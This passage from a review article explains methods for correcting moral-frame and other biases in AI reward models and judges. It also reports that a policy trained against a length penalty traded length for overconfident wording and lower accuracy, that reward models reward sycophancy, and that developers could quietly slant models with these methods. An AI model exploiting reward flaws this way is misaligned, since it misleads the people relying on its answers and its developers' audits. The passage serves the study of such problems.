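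Gaebler and colleagues also tried a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, so that labels could not reverse a criterion's purpose. The results were similar. Gaebler and colleagues left the two political criteria unconstrained, and a developer would probably have to leave moral frames unconstrained too, since no frame is good or bad in every answer.

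The researchers acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly control behaviours it leaves out, and that these may replace the ones it penalises. They also selected answers from fixed sets of candidates and did not use reinforcement learning, which can exploit flaws in a reward more heavily. The method doesn't determine whose values the weights should reflect.

### Correcting a judge's confidence

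Developers who can't retrain a judge can correct its output. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CallM, a method for judges that output a confidence score that people will prefer one of two answers. CallM corrects these scores against people's actual choices so that they are right on average within each group of comparisons as well as overall, a property called multicalibration.

Suppose a judge gives an 80% probability that people will prefer the care version in each of a set of comparisons, but people choose it only 62% of the time. Multicalibration would lower that probability to about 62%. The judge would still pick the care version every time, because 62% is above half, so the correction helps only if the developer uses the probabilities instead of just the verdicts.

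CallM searches for patterns in the judge's errors without needing a list of groups in advance. It uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ in meaning. In tests on five preference datasets, mainly with an open model from Meta as the judge, the median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for a preference for the judge's own model family. The other methods achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. The judge's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

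The method needs many human judgements. The remaining error for position was 2.8% in the largest dataset, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% in the smallest, which had 709. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, and pairs of answers that differ only in moral frame are probably very rare in ordinary preference data.

A more basic limit is that CallM treats people's choices as correct. If annotators favour care, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict that they do. That suits a developer who wants to represent annotators, but not one who wants equal scores for equal content. The method also can't show whether the moral frame caused the judge's errors or was only correlated with the cause.

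### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues adjust a finished reward model from the inside. As Yu and colleagues did for the moral foundations, they subtract average internal states to find a direction *p* for a feature, here scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from *h*, the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the model scores it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

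The number *α* controls how much they remove, and 1 means all of it.

The method worked well for simple features. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had overcorrected for length. The method reduced that preference too. Removing the directions for length, position and expressions of uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

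Removing a direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favoured confident wording more when an answer was correct. Removing the direction fully raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in a Llama-based model that had been better calibrated to begin with.

The researchers couldn't use the method to reduce sycophancy, a reward model's preference for agreeing with users who are wrong, without side effects such as less agreement with users who are right. They class sycophancy as a complex bias, meaning one entangled with information that the reward model needs, and give fairness as another example. Moral-frame preferences could also be complex biases. A reward model that could no longer detect care might have no frame preference when grading answers about lead pipes, but be worse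 at recognising a good reply to someone who is grieving.

A developer could find the direction for care by subtracting the average for the liberty versions from the average for the care versions. In a standard reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. On the pairs that defined the direction, the average frame effect after the correction is then

$$\text{new gap} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{old gap}$$

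Setting *α* to 1 always makes the average gap on those pairs zero, even if the direction represents care poorly in other answers. A fair test therefore needs new pairs on new topics.

### Giving each person separate weights

The remedies so far still produce one score for everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead gives each annotator separate weights on six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. An answer gets a score from −2 to 2 on each foundation, and each annotator's reward model computes the answer's reward as the weighted sum of those scores. The reward models of a "jury" of annotators then rank the possible answers and vote on which one the system gives.

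Suppose the care version of the lead-pipe advice scores 2 on care, the authority version scores 2 on authority, and both score zero on everything else. With Freedman's average weights for a modern progressive (1.2 for care and −0.4 for authority), the care version gets 2.4 and the authority version gets −0.8. With the weights for a 16th-century traditionalist (0.5 and 1.2), the care version gets 1.0 and the authority version gets 2.4. The scores still favor one frame over the other, but anyone can see the preferences behind them and whose preferences they are.

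Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral foundations were set by hand. Reward models fitted to about 20 comparisons per person picked the answer that person preferred in 86% to 91% of new pairs. Real people would be harder to predict, because the simulated ones chose answers using the same six foundations as the reward models.

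The choice of voting rule sometimes changed the outcome. On a question about gender equality, juries drawn from all three periods most often chose one answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and a different one under the Borda and Copeland rules. Juries from a single period usually chose the same answer under all four rules. Freedman also cites a proof that ordinary RLHF implicitly combines annotators' preferences by Borda count, so a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices is using that voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

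The candidate answers took different positions on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, so the experiment doesn't isolate moral frames. Freedman also set the answers' scores on the foundations in advance. In practice, a grader would probably have to assign those scores, and its scoring could be biased.

### A correction needs a name for the frame

Almost all of these methods require someone to identify the frame first. A rewriter needs an instruction, a rubric needs a criterion, and finding a direction inside a reward model requires two sets of labelled examples. For example, Freedman's six foundations don't include liberty, so the liberty version of the lead-pipe advice would score close to zero on all of them, and the system couldn't record a preference for it.

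CallM comes closest to avoiding this requirement, but it can correct a pattern only if the numerical representation of the answers contains enough information about it. When the researchers specified which comparisons belonged to the position, length and family groups, the remaining error still fell further on every dataset, by about a third on average for length.

*RewardExplainer* automates the search for irrelevant features that a reward model favors. A model generates explanations for the reward model's preferences, and the researchers keep those that seem unrelated to the quality of the answers. They then add each suspect feature to rejected answers and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs. The search could reveal a frame preference that nobody had thought to look for. But someone still has to decide whether an appeal to compassion is unrelated to quality, and people with different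 standards for error will disagree. The method also adds the features only to rejected answers, so it could overcorrect in the same way as the one-sided pairs for lists and sycophancy.

Anyone who can name a frame can also use these methods to favour it. In the formula for removing a direction, setting *α* to 2 turns an average preference of 0.5 for care into a preference of 0.5 for liberty. Training a reward model on counterfactual pairs in which the care version always wins would make it favour care, and CallM could fit a judge to the choices of one party's voters. Gaebler and colleagues moved models in both political directions by changing a single number. Outsiders could spot such a change if the developer published the rubric's weights. Fine-tuning a reward model on slanted pairs leaves no similar record, so outsiders would need access to the model's scores and a matched-pair audit to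 detect the change.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can succeed in an audit and still make the trained policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and penalized every token in the reward. The largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Both stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop.

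One likely reason is that a policy can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. Moral frames have similar links to other features. If a developer removed a reward model's preference for care but not its preference for warmth, a policy could keep earning the same extra reward by sounding warmer.

Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and moral judgement. They collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person asking were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage a model to excuse bad behaviour, although sycophancy did not clearly increase in the team's own training run.

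A proof shows that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that replaces the bias or overcorrects it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with identical test results, which differ only in the policy the developer starts with. Training then leads to different outcomes, because each policy writes answers that differ from those in the test.

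A matched-pair audit, which is a test of this kind, can show that a frame effect has disappeared from a reward model's scores on the audited answers, but the developer also has to examine how the corrected scores change a policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-*n* selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and measuring changes in other features as well as the target. For moral frames, those features should include tone, length and the position that the answers take.

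None of the 30 published studies of bias corrections in the review reported enough evidence to rule out a replacement bias. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five tested the method of Fein and colleagues, which several of the researchers who conducted the review had helped develop. Selecting the best of several answers after using this method to correct for length still improved quality with four of the five reward models.
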